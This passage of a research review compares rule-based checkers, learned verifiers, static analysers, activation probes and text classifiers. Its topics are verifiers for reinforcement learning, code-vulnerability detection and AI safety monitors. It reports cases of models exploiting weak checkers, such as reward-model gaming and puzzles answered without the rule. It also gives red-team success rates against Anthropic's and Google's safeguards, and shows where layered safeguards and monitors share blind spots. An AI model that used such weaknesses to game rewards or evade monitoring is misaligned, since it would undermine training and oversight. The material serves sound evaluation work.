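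The rules offer less protection when they reject every answer to a question, because the reward model alone then determines which answers training reinforces. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which enlarges even tiny differences in the reward model's scores. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.

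### Bugs in rule-based checkers

A rule-based checker may still accept wrong answers, despite the near-perfect precision in these studies. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for errors in four rule-based checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that kept or changed their meaning. The rewriting method determines the correct verdict, so nobody had to label the results.

The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent versions. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them, and one often rejected an expression only because a full stop followed it. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration. Real answers contain these variations less often than the test did, so the acceptance rates don't predict performance in use.

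One checker also had a serious false-accept bug. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the true value was 10,000 or more. On an invoice for €1 million, the same tolerance would allow an error of up to €100. The checker accepted 16% of off-by-one answers across all the numbers tested, but that average doesn't show how predictable the bug is.

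Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends searching for bugs in a checker before training begins, by generating faulty outputs and comparing the checker's verdicts with those of a stricter one. Math-Verify, a widely used library, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but did not clearly mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A stricter checker accepted none of the ten, but it could interpret only 76% of the test cases, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

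Ray also built deliberately weak checkers for structured records that a model uses to call other software. A version that tested only whether the required fields were present accepted 437 of 500 faulty records. Checking the name of the requested tool reduced this to 374, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Further tests for unexpected fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text brought it to zero.

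A high rejection rate can be misleading too. A standard schema-testing library rejected all 80 faulty records in Ray's test, but only because it couldn't read their format. It would presumably have rejected good records in that format as well.

Missing rules can be as harmful as faulty code. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a checker for a written policy got 10.1% of 124,416 possible cases wrong when one rule was missing. Models can also exploit a rule that tests the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite logic puzzles in which the checker looked only at how a model classified the examples. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the classifications without working out the general rule the puzzles asked for.

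Some rule-based checkers are accurate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write a separate coded checker for each of several thousand false mathematical claims. One of the researchers reviewed 177 verdicts and found 97.7% correct. Of the 101 acceptances, 2 were wrong, and the 95% interval for that false-accept rate extends to about 7%. The coded checkers in *VerifierBench* rejected far more good solutions, but a valid counterexample is easier to define exactly than a well-completed office task.

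### Choosing a checker by type of answer

If rules and models are good at different things, a system can send each answer to the checker that handles its type best. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared several rule-based checkers and one learned checker with human labels for 5,556 answers:

| Type of answer | Accuracy of the best rule-based checker | Accuracy of the learned checker |
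|---|---|---|
| Number with a written unit | 100% | 94.6% |
| Small number | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Fraction | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Interval or list of values | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Other symbolic expression | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Answer ending in a full stop | 83.8% | 86.7% |

The learned checker's figures come from a subset in which the rules often disagreed, so it probably checked harder cases. Choosing the best checker for each type gave 97.1% accuracy on the 55.6% of answers the chosen checkers covered, while one simple rule-based checker covered every answer with 89.5% accuracy. The comparison favors the combined system, because Xin chose the checkers with the same labels used to measure their accuracy, and the answers that system covered may have been easier.

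The rules' errors also had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, so the eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Taking more answers from the same model therefore does little to average out a rule's mistakes, since the model tends to write all its answers in the same form. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the correlation.

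In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that twelve language-model monitors of payments had a shared failure that no way of combining them could overcome, and that adding a rule engine removed it.

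## Studies that combine static analysis and models to check code

The mathematics checkers could compare each answer with a reference, but people looking for security flaws in a program have none, so they run a static analyser, which examines code without executing it, or ask a language model to review the code. The best available count suggests that the two methods miss mostly different flaws, so running both finds more than running either alone. A pipeline can lose most of that benefit if the model is given only the analyser's alarms, or is given the analyser's conclusions before it reaches its own.

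### How each one reads code

The simplest rules in a static analyser match patterns, such as a call to an outdated encryption function. Others trace how data moves through a program. In taint analysis, the rules list sources (where outside input enters), sinks (operations that are dangerous if an attacker controls them) and functions that make input safe. The analyser raises an alarm if data can get from a source to a sink without passing through one of those functions.

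For example, one program converts articles to PDF by inserting a label into a command that it passes to the operating system. A user who controls the label can add their own command. An analyser can detect this flaw without information about the program's purpose, as long as its rules list the source and the sink.

A language model receives the code, or tools for searching it, and reports places that look vulnerable. It doesn't need a rule for each flaw, so it can find a missing permission check, for example on a page that shows invoice 1042 to anyone who types that number into the address bar. Taint rules can't easily detect this flaw, because displaying an invoice isn't dangerous in itself.

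Tal, Liu and colleagues found this split in a test of 20 web applications (*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, 2026). Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, found all three permission flaws, and the analyser Snyk Code found none. Snyk Code did better on open redirects, finding all 11 to the agent's five. In an open redirect, a link to a trusted site forwards visitors to an address that an attacker chose.

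### What average detection rates leave out

Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, compared three analysers with three models on ten small C# projects containing 63 known flaws. Their published averages give a tool zero precision on any project where it reports nothing, which makes the cautious analysers look careless. Adding up the findings across all ten projects is fairer:

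| Checker | Flaws found | Share of its findings that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 21% | 13% |
| CodeQL | 33% | 19% |
| Snyk Code | 67% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 26% |
| Mistral Large | 76% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83% | 26% |

The models had an easy task because each project fitted into one short prompt. The scoring also ignored the models' line numbers, which were always wrong.

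These rates don't show whether an analyser and a model complement each other. GPT-4.1 missed eight flaws, and based on the counts for each project, Snyk Code could have found anywhere from none to six of them.

### Flaws found by both, by one and by neither

Tal and colleagues measured the overlap between the flaws that Snyk Code and the Claude Code agent found in 20 applications, which contained 108 flaws in total. A finding counted only if it gave the right type of flaw and the right location to within two lines. Both tools found 73 of the flaws, Snyk Code alone found 16, the agent alone found 12, and both missed 7. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 4. The correlation between their misses (phi) is about 0.18, but with only 108 flaws the true value could be zero.

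The published counts also show what other partners would have added to the same agent, which missed 23 flaws on its own:

| Second checker | Flaws it missed | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 19 | 7 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model | 35 | 21 | 7 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Terra | 73 | 19 | 16 | 0.17 |

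The second Anthropic model caught only two of the agent's 23 misses, while the analyser caught 16. The OpenAI tool's errors were about as weakly correlated with the agent's as the analyser's were, but it missed so much that it caught only four of the flaws the agent missed. Many of its misses occurred because it tended to report the first line of a function instead of the dangerous line further down.

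The low correlation between the analyser and the agent came partly from the agent's instructions. Claude Code's built-in review command excludes one type of flaw and asks for two others, including open redirects, to be reported only at extremely high confidence. Tal and colleagues replaced that command with a general audit prompt and reran the agent on 19 of the applications. The agent then found 93 of 105 flaws, up from 83, but the agent and analyser together found 98, no more than they had with the original command. The correlation rose to about 0.39, so choosing the prompt with the lower error correlation would have meant choosing the one with which the agent found fewer flaws.

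Running both checkers also produces more findings to review.
Together, Snyk Code and the original agent reported 539 findings, which matched 101 known flaws. Most of the extra findings came from Snyk Code and were of types the test didn't score, mainly passwords written into the code. Among the scored types, 31% of Snyk Code's findings and 19% of the agent's matched nothing on the list of known flaws. Not all of these were false alarms, since the AI tools found at least seven real flaws missing from the list.

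All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the analyser. Each AI tool ran only once per application, and AI models planted many of the flaws, which may have made those flaws easier for similar models to find. Snyk Code's output was identical in three runs, but Gnieciak and Szandala describe it as a hybrid of machine learning and conventional static analysis, so it is not a purely rule-based checker.

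Flaws that occur naturally may be harder to find. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested the analyser Semgrep and six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one published flaw. Semgrep, with its free rules, found none of the flaws. Between them, the models found three, though the best model succeeded in only 63% of its runs.

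All six models missed the fourth flaw, in a total of 90 runs, and so did the pattern matcher, which works very differently. The flaw let an attacker post a comment containing code that would run in other visitors' browsers. The plugin first neutralised the dangerous characters in the comment, then rearranged the text, which made it dangerous again. The models that examined this code detected the first step and classified the input as safe.

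### Ensembles made only of language models

Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, combined the verdicts of four older models, including GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. When an alarm from any one model was enough, the models together found 42% of the flaws, but only 16% of their alarms were right. With a majority vote, about 51% of the alarms were right, but the models found about 28% of the flaws, judging by the published scores.

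More than half of the flaws therefore got past all four models. Together, the models did well on database injection, but every way of combining their verdicts did badly on integer overflows, writes beyond the end of a memory buffer, and uses of null pointers. Some of the misses may be errors in naming the type of flaw, since GPT-3.5 gave the exact type for 29% of the flaws and at least the right family for 60%.

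Using more and newer models doesn't remove the problem. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models a description of a type of flaw and asked them to find the files responsible in real software projects. On 38.4% of the 500 tasks, none of the models named a correct file. The task was demanding, since each model could run only 15 search commands, and a file counted as correct only if developers later changed it to fix the flaw.

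*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five open models to detect vulnerable code and compared each one with a combination of all five. It measured F1, a score that balances missed flaws against false alarms. On a dataset where nearly half of the functions were vulnerable, the single models scored 60 to 61 and the combination scored 63. On another, where only about a tenth were vulnerable, the combination scored 33, slightly below each model on its own.

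Only boosting helped on the second dataset, raising F1 from 34–35 to 38–40. Boosting trains successive copies of one model and gives more weight to the examples that earlier copies got wrong. In this case, it helped more than adding models from other developers.

### Adding an analyser, and which one

Sabir and colleagues also built pipelines in which models write code and other components check and repair it. The table shows the share of finished programs in which CodeQL found no flaw, for two sets of programming tasks.

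| Pipeline | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no checking | 48% | 79% |
| Models vote on one another's code | 57% | 79% |
| Models must all agree that the code is safe | 71% | 79% |
| Several models write, CodeQL selects | 79% | 98% |
| The same, with models repairing what fails | 96% | 94% |
| CodeQL, repair and cross-checking by models | 97% | 99% |

Sabir and colleagues conclude that an analyser is necessary for reliably secure code. The results support this less strongly than they seem to, because CodeQL both filtered the programs and graded them. Flaws that CodeQL can't detect are missed in every row of the results, and only the pipelines without CodeQL could be marked down for flaws that it would have caught earlier. A fair test would need a different method for the final grading.

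Another analyser, Bandit, passed every program for the 74 Python tasks, including one or two in which CodeQL found flaws. On these programs, using both as judges gave the same result as using CodeQL alone.

### Models that review an analyser's alarms

Many companies run a static analyser over all their code and then use a model to dismiss its false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm and more than 90% of alarms are false. The test set had 433 alarms, of which 105 were real bugs.

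Asking a model directly whether each alarm was real worked badly. Depending on the model, it removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms and dismissed 16% to 38% of the real bugs. The best method first used static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the flagged line, then asked the model whether those conditions could all be true at once. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but still dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

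Suppose an analyser raises 1,000 alarms and 100 of them are real bugs. With the most cautious version of this method, developers would read about 142 alarms instead of 1,000 but miss 12 of the real bugs. At ten minutes an alarm, that saves more than 140 hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 12 missed bugs could do.

As in any cascade, the second checker can't recover bugs that the first never passes on. The Tencent data contain only alarms, so they can't show how many bugs the analyser missed. That number can be large. *Recall Without Discrimination* (Rajan, 2026) cites tests on real Python flaws in which CodeQL detected 10.8%, Bandit 5.3% and a third analyser none. Even a perfect reviewer of CodeQL's alarms would have missed 89% of those flaws.

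The same limit applies when rules choose which files a model reads. DeepSec, a scanner that Tal and colleagues tested, selects files this way to save money. It selected none of the relevant files for 52 of the 108 flaws, so the model could not find those flaws.

### What happens when the model reads the analyser's notes

A model that sees an analyser's output might correct it or simply accept it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this by changing the notes and leaving the code alone. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function. For each one it gives assurances, which are checks that protect the operation, and alarms, which are checks that are missing. They ran it on 916 pairs of real functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its patched version, and asked models from four vendors to judge each version. There were six conditions:

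- no notes
- all the notes, all of them true
- only true notes about the operations that the patch affected
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance that the vulnerable version contains the missing check
- a false alarm that the patched version lacks the check it has just gained

A model could refute the false notes by reading the function. For example, one false assurance was that line 12 contained a check, but that line only returned an error code.

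True notes hardly helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by 2 percentage points (95% interval −3 to +7). To isolate the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations:

| Model | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false assurance | Patched code cleared, true notes | Patched code cleared, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
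| DeepSeek Flash with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

The V4 Pro figures cover fewer than 30 functions of each kind, so its changes could be due to chance. False assurances led DeepSeek Chat to miss real flaws, while false alarms made its verdicts more accurate. Its answers suggest that this was because it checked alarms more carefully than assurances. After an alarm, it usually went to the line in question, found the check and cleared the function. After an assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

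This happened mostly because the notes went unchecked. When Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek Chat to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Part of the gap may arise because finding a check is easier than establishing that there isn't one. DeepSeek Chat also wrongly refuted 45% of the true alarms, so using a model to dismiss alarms risks discarding real ones.

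Accuracy can hide this deference. Qwen Plus called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained, so a false alarm had little room to change its verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

They devised this measure after seeing the first four models' results, then fixed the analysis before testing seven new models. False assurances increased "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, but false alarms reduced "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The asymmetry, calculated from unrounded figures, was 16 points (95% interval 10 to 24). In four of the seven models, false assurances lowered the share of real flaws found by 13 to 19 points. Another model, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions, and its verdicts hardly changed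 with either kind of note.

Better instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the original functions. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call compared each note with the code, and the reviewer then received the results showing which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. Qwen Plus improved from 78% to 84%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

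The size of the effect outside the experiment is uncertain. It varied between samples. False assurances barely affected Qwen Plus at first, but it lost 11 points on the new pairs. The notes were also artificial. Many analysers report only alarms, and Liu and Gao didn't test whether models treat an analyser's silence as an assurance.

Even so, the experiment shows that two very different checkers can stop being independent when one's errors cause some of the other's. Suppose an analyser wrongly clears 20% of flaws and a model working alone independently misses 25%. Both then miss 5% of flaws. If the model sees the analyser's mistaken reports that the code is safe and misses 36% of those flaws, as DeepSeek Chat did, both miss 7.2%.

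Giving a model true alarms may not help much either. Tal and colleagues ran a version of the Claude Code agent that had to call Snyk Code and receive its findings before reporting. It found 80 flaws, while the same agent without Snyk Code's findings found 81. The 80 included none of the 16 flaws that Snyk Code had found and the stronger agent had missed. The agent's instructions told it to exclude or restrict the types of at least nine of those 16, which probably explains much of the loss. Merging Snyk Code's own list with the agent's report, instead of letting the agent decide which findings to keep, would have brought the total to between 96 and 101.

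## Safeguards that combine activation probes, classifiers and filters

Nearly all the learned checkers described so far read text, but some companies now pair them with activation probes, which read the internal state of the model they monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic a probe and a text classifier did better together than two text classifiers. But Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of probes on different models were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' own answers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic tested a probe with a text classifier, while Gorbett and colleagues tested only pairs of the same kind, such as two probes.

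### What an activation probe reads

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Developers find the weights by training on examples with labels such as "harmful" or "harmless". A text classifier for the same task is usually a separate language model that takes the conversation as input and outputs a label.

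The monitored model already computes its activations, so running a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Probes can also be accurate. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that a linear probe with 5,377 parameters detected harmful prompts better than GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

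A probe's errors might differ from a text classifier's because a model may represent something internally that doesn't show in its text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on financial calculations by three small models. The probes helped most with answers the models gave confidently, where the models' own stated probabilities are least useful. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' confidence on the claims each model was most confident about. On a test of common misconceptions, the probes were better at distinguishing true claims from false ones for all 15 models, but on most of their other datasets the typical advantage was small.

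Probes also have their own failure modes. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), a typo sharply changes the activations at one token, and the effect fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads only that token may give a wrong result, while one that reads a few tokens later is much less affected.

But probes and text classifiers may also share errors. If they are trained on the same labelled examples, both may learn the same mistaken association, for example between a scientific topic and harmful intent. And if the monitored model doesn't classify a request as harmful, its activations may not help a probe detect the harm.

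A probe needs access to the model's activations, so an organisation that uses another company's model through an ordinary API can't add one. It can use only checkers that read text.

### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

Anthropic's system is designed to detect answers that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers. The small classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one is based on an internal model about a third of the size. All three evaluate an answer together with the request that led to it.

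The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. The researchers set each system's cut-off so that it refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. At that setting, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attempts, fewer than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one.

Cunningham and colleagues then combined the checkers in pairs by taking a weighted average of their scores. Pairing the small classifier with the extra-small one helped modestly, while pairing it with the probe helped substantially and let through fewer attempts than any other system in the comparison. The small classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the extra-small classifier's, which they think explains the larger gain.

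They chose the weight for each pair on the test set, which could exaggerate the benefit of combining. The exaggeration is probably small, because each pair has only one weight to set and equal weighting worked almost as well for the probe paired with the small classifier.

The effect of the labels is harder to assess. The probe learned from graded scores from another text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, so it may have inherited that classifier's blind spots. The two text classifiers learned from yes/no labels, and this difference could account for some of the lower correlation. The probe was about as accurate when trained on yes/no labels, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same errors. All the evidence comes from one developer and one subject area.

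### The system in production

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works as a cascade. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, the classifier gives it −1, and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. The final score is 0.65, so the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier alone would have passed it.

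Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that doesn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The classifier therefore clears most of the exchanges the probe sends it, which lets Anthropic set the probe's threshold low without refusing many harmless requests. However, a harmful exchange that the probe scores below the threshold never reaches the classifier.

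Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, and nobody knows how many harmful ones the system passed, so the flag rate isn't an error rate. The system's clearest benefit is that it needs about an eighth of the computing power of an earlier cascade of two text classifiers. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a plain-language account, puts the extra computation at about 1%.

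The evidence that the production system also misses fewer attacks is weak. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one method that produced detailed answers to most of the harmful questions. They had found five such methods in 569,000 attempts against the earlier cascade. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have yielded 1.7 such methods on average, so finding only one could easily be due to chance. The new system also refused slightly more production traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

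### Google's cascade

Google has also deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which presents research that informed the deployment, describes a cascade that combines a probe with a language model prompted to classify requests. The cascade passes requests whose probe score is below the lower of two thresholds and blocks those above the upper one. The language model decides the cases in between, and its verdict replaces the probe's instead of being averaged with it.

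On its own, the probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two were good at different things:

| Type of request | Probe wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful, within a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful, developing over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful, disguised with a published technique | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful, disguised by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |
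| Harmless question about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Kramár and colleagues didn't measure how often the probe and Flash missed the same request, but the table gives some indication. Both had their highest miss rates on the same two types of harmful request. In an equal mix of the five harmful types, 2.7% of requests would get past both if their errors were independent within each type, compared with 1.9% if their errors were independent overall. The true figure would be higher if they tended to miss the same requests within a type.

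The cascade also provides evidence that the probe and Flash make different errors. The best version sent about 8% of requests to Flash (an appendix puts the figure at about 3%) and had a lower error score than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, which implies that the probe was right about some clear-cut cases that Flash would have got wrong. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

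The cascade's lead in accuracy is uncertain because the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped. The error score weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer joint misses. The study covers only requests, not answers, and only one kind of misuse.

### Pairs of probes on different models

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether probes on two different models accept the same false claim less often than the models' own answers do. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, inferences from short texts and film reviews.

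They compared each model's probability of answering "yes" to the question of whether a claim was true with a probe on its final layer. The main type of probe, called a mass-mean probe, measures whether a claim's activations are closer to the average for true claims or to the average for false ones. After adjusting the cut-offs so that a model's answers and its probe accepted equally many claims, they found:

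| | Two models' answers | Two models' probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

By the joint-miss identity, 3.9 points of the 4.2-point improvement come from the probes' greater accuracy and 0.3 points from the correlation term. A second type of probe, fitted by logistic regression, gave a similar result. Joint acceptance fell from 14.5% to 8.8%, although the probes' errors were clearly more correlated than the answers' errors.

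The improvement varied widely. Probes cut joint acceptance on common misconceptions from 21.0% to 10.2%, but made no clear difference on simple facts and did slightly worse on reading comprehension.

The comparison favours probes on accuracy, because they were trained on labelled claims while the models answered without training for the task. It may also inflate the correlation between the probes' errors, because both probes in a pair were trained on the same claims. When the researchers trained the two probes on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and didn't fall for mass-mean probes, so shared training claims explain only a small part of the correlation.

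Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the number of joint errors:

| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Joint acceptance, same family | Joint acceptance, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made such pairs look worse. Without them, mixing families reduced joint acceptance by about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes. That one-point reduction was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

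Individual pairs differed much more than that, with joint acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a few candidate pairs is probably more useful than choosing by family. On average, the second probe caught only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe had accepted.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify the claims that both probes had wrongly accepted. A detector trained on both models' activations worked fairly well, but one trained on a single model's worked just as well. Ranking the claims with a more accurate probe worked better than either, so in this case improving one checker did more to expose shared errors than looking for patterns across two.

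### Whether the two results conflict

The difference in pairing explains much of the apparent conflict. Gorbett and colleagues compared two probes with two sets of answers, and never paired a probe with a text-based checker. Two probes can have highly correlated errors even when a probe and a text classifier do not. Similarly, in the earlier fault-finding experiment, two code readers missed more of the same faults than a reader and a tester did.

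Their data are little help in estimating how well a mixed pair would have done. Under Littlewood and Miller's model, at most 11.2% of the false claims would get past both a probe on one model and the answers of another. That limit is halfway between 13.3% and 9.1%, so a mixed pair might do better or worse than two probes.

The two studies also used different measures. Gorbett and colleagues calculated the correlation between errors, while Cunningham and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two checkers order all the exchanges by score. If the probe let through 1.4% of 7,000 attempts, it missed about 100. Another checker could order the remaining 6,900 quite differently and still miss the same 100, so a low rank correlation is only indirect evidence that the two make different errors.

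Accuracy may also explain part of Anthropic's result, as it did for Gorbett and colleagues. The probe was more accurate than the extra-small classifier, so combining it with the small classifier would have worked better even if the errors were equally correlated. Suppose the small classifier and the probe each miss 2% of harmful exchanges, the extra-small classifier misses 4%, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.4. If harmful exchanges had to get past both checkers, 1.2% would get past the two text classifiers, but only 0.8% would get past the probe and the small classifier. Anthropic averages scores instead, but adding a more accurate checker should help with that method too.

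The two studies also used different tasks. If two models learned the same misconception, accurate probes of their activations would both reproduce it. Deciding whether an exchange breaks a safety policy may depend less on such beliefs, so a probe and a text classifier could differ more. This is a guess, since neither study tested both tasks.

Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that adding a probe improves a text classifier, but weaker evidence that diversity is the cause. A stronger test would pair the small classifier with a second text classifier, as accurate as the probe and trained on the same labels, and count the cases both miss.

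### Seven layered safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a more varied group. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to misuse. They count four of the seven as learned, including a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable. The other three are:

- a token-anomaly statistic, which looks for unusual text without using any model and is the closest of the seven to a rule-based checker
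- a priming prompt, which adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- a perturbation aggregator, which runs the model on four slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority response

The priming prompt and the aggregator have no trained parts of their own, but they work through the model they protect, so they aren't independent of it.

One test put the same 800 adversarial prompts through each safeguard separately:

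| Safeguard | Learned | Prompts blocked | Prompts that produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | yes | 0 | 73.5% |
| Probe, early layer | yes | 0 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | no | 7 | 72.8% |
| Priming prompt | no | 0 | 71.3% |
| Probe, middle layer | yes | 30 | 71.1% |
| Perturbation aggregator | no | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model (a text classifier) | yes | 786 | 1.4% |

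The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.0 on these prompts because neither blocked anything, so the figure is not evidence that they share weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, which makes this problem easy to see.

They also measured diversity by recording which of 100 harmful requests succeeded against each safeguard, using prompts prepared separately for each one, and correlating the results between safeguards. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model. Two separate runs against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that by more than chance could explain. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without any safeguard reduced the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17, so most of the overlap came from the difficulty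 of the requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The safeguards without learned parts showed no clear sign of failing independently of the learned ones. The token-anomaly statistic blocked almost nothing, so the test couldn't show whether a rule would catch what learned safeguards miss. The aggregator's correlations with the other safeguards were slightly lower, between 0.49 and 0.55. But its results were also the least repeatable, correlating at only 0.42 between runs of the same test, which alone would lower those correlations.

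On a second model, Llama-2, the token-anomaly statistic blocked 295 of 800 prompts, including many that would otherwise have succeeded. Some pairs of safeguards were also less correlated on Llama-2 than their separate effects would suggest. A simple filter that adds almost nothing on one model can therefore still help on another.

On Vicuna, the guard model alone let through 9 of 300 attempts, and all seven safeguards together let through 7, a difference that could easily be chance. With prompts from a different source, the guard model alone let through 19% instead of 3%, so a different set of prompts could also change how much the other safeguards add.

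Testing the safeguards separately overstated how well they would work together. Without the guard model, 47% of the requests had succeeded against all six remaining safeguards when each was tested alone, but 57% succeeded when the six ran together. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so combining them reduced the success rate by 8 percentage points, not the 18 that the separate tests had suggested.

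The safeguards' refusals of harmless requests also overlapped more than they would if they were independent. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 81 expected under independence. The full system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, even though the overlap should have limited false refusals. The priming prompt and the aggregator change how the model responds, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately.
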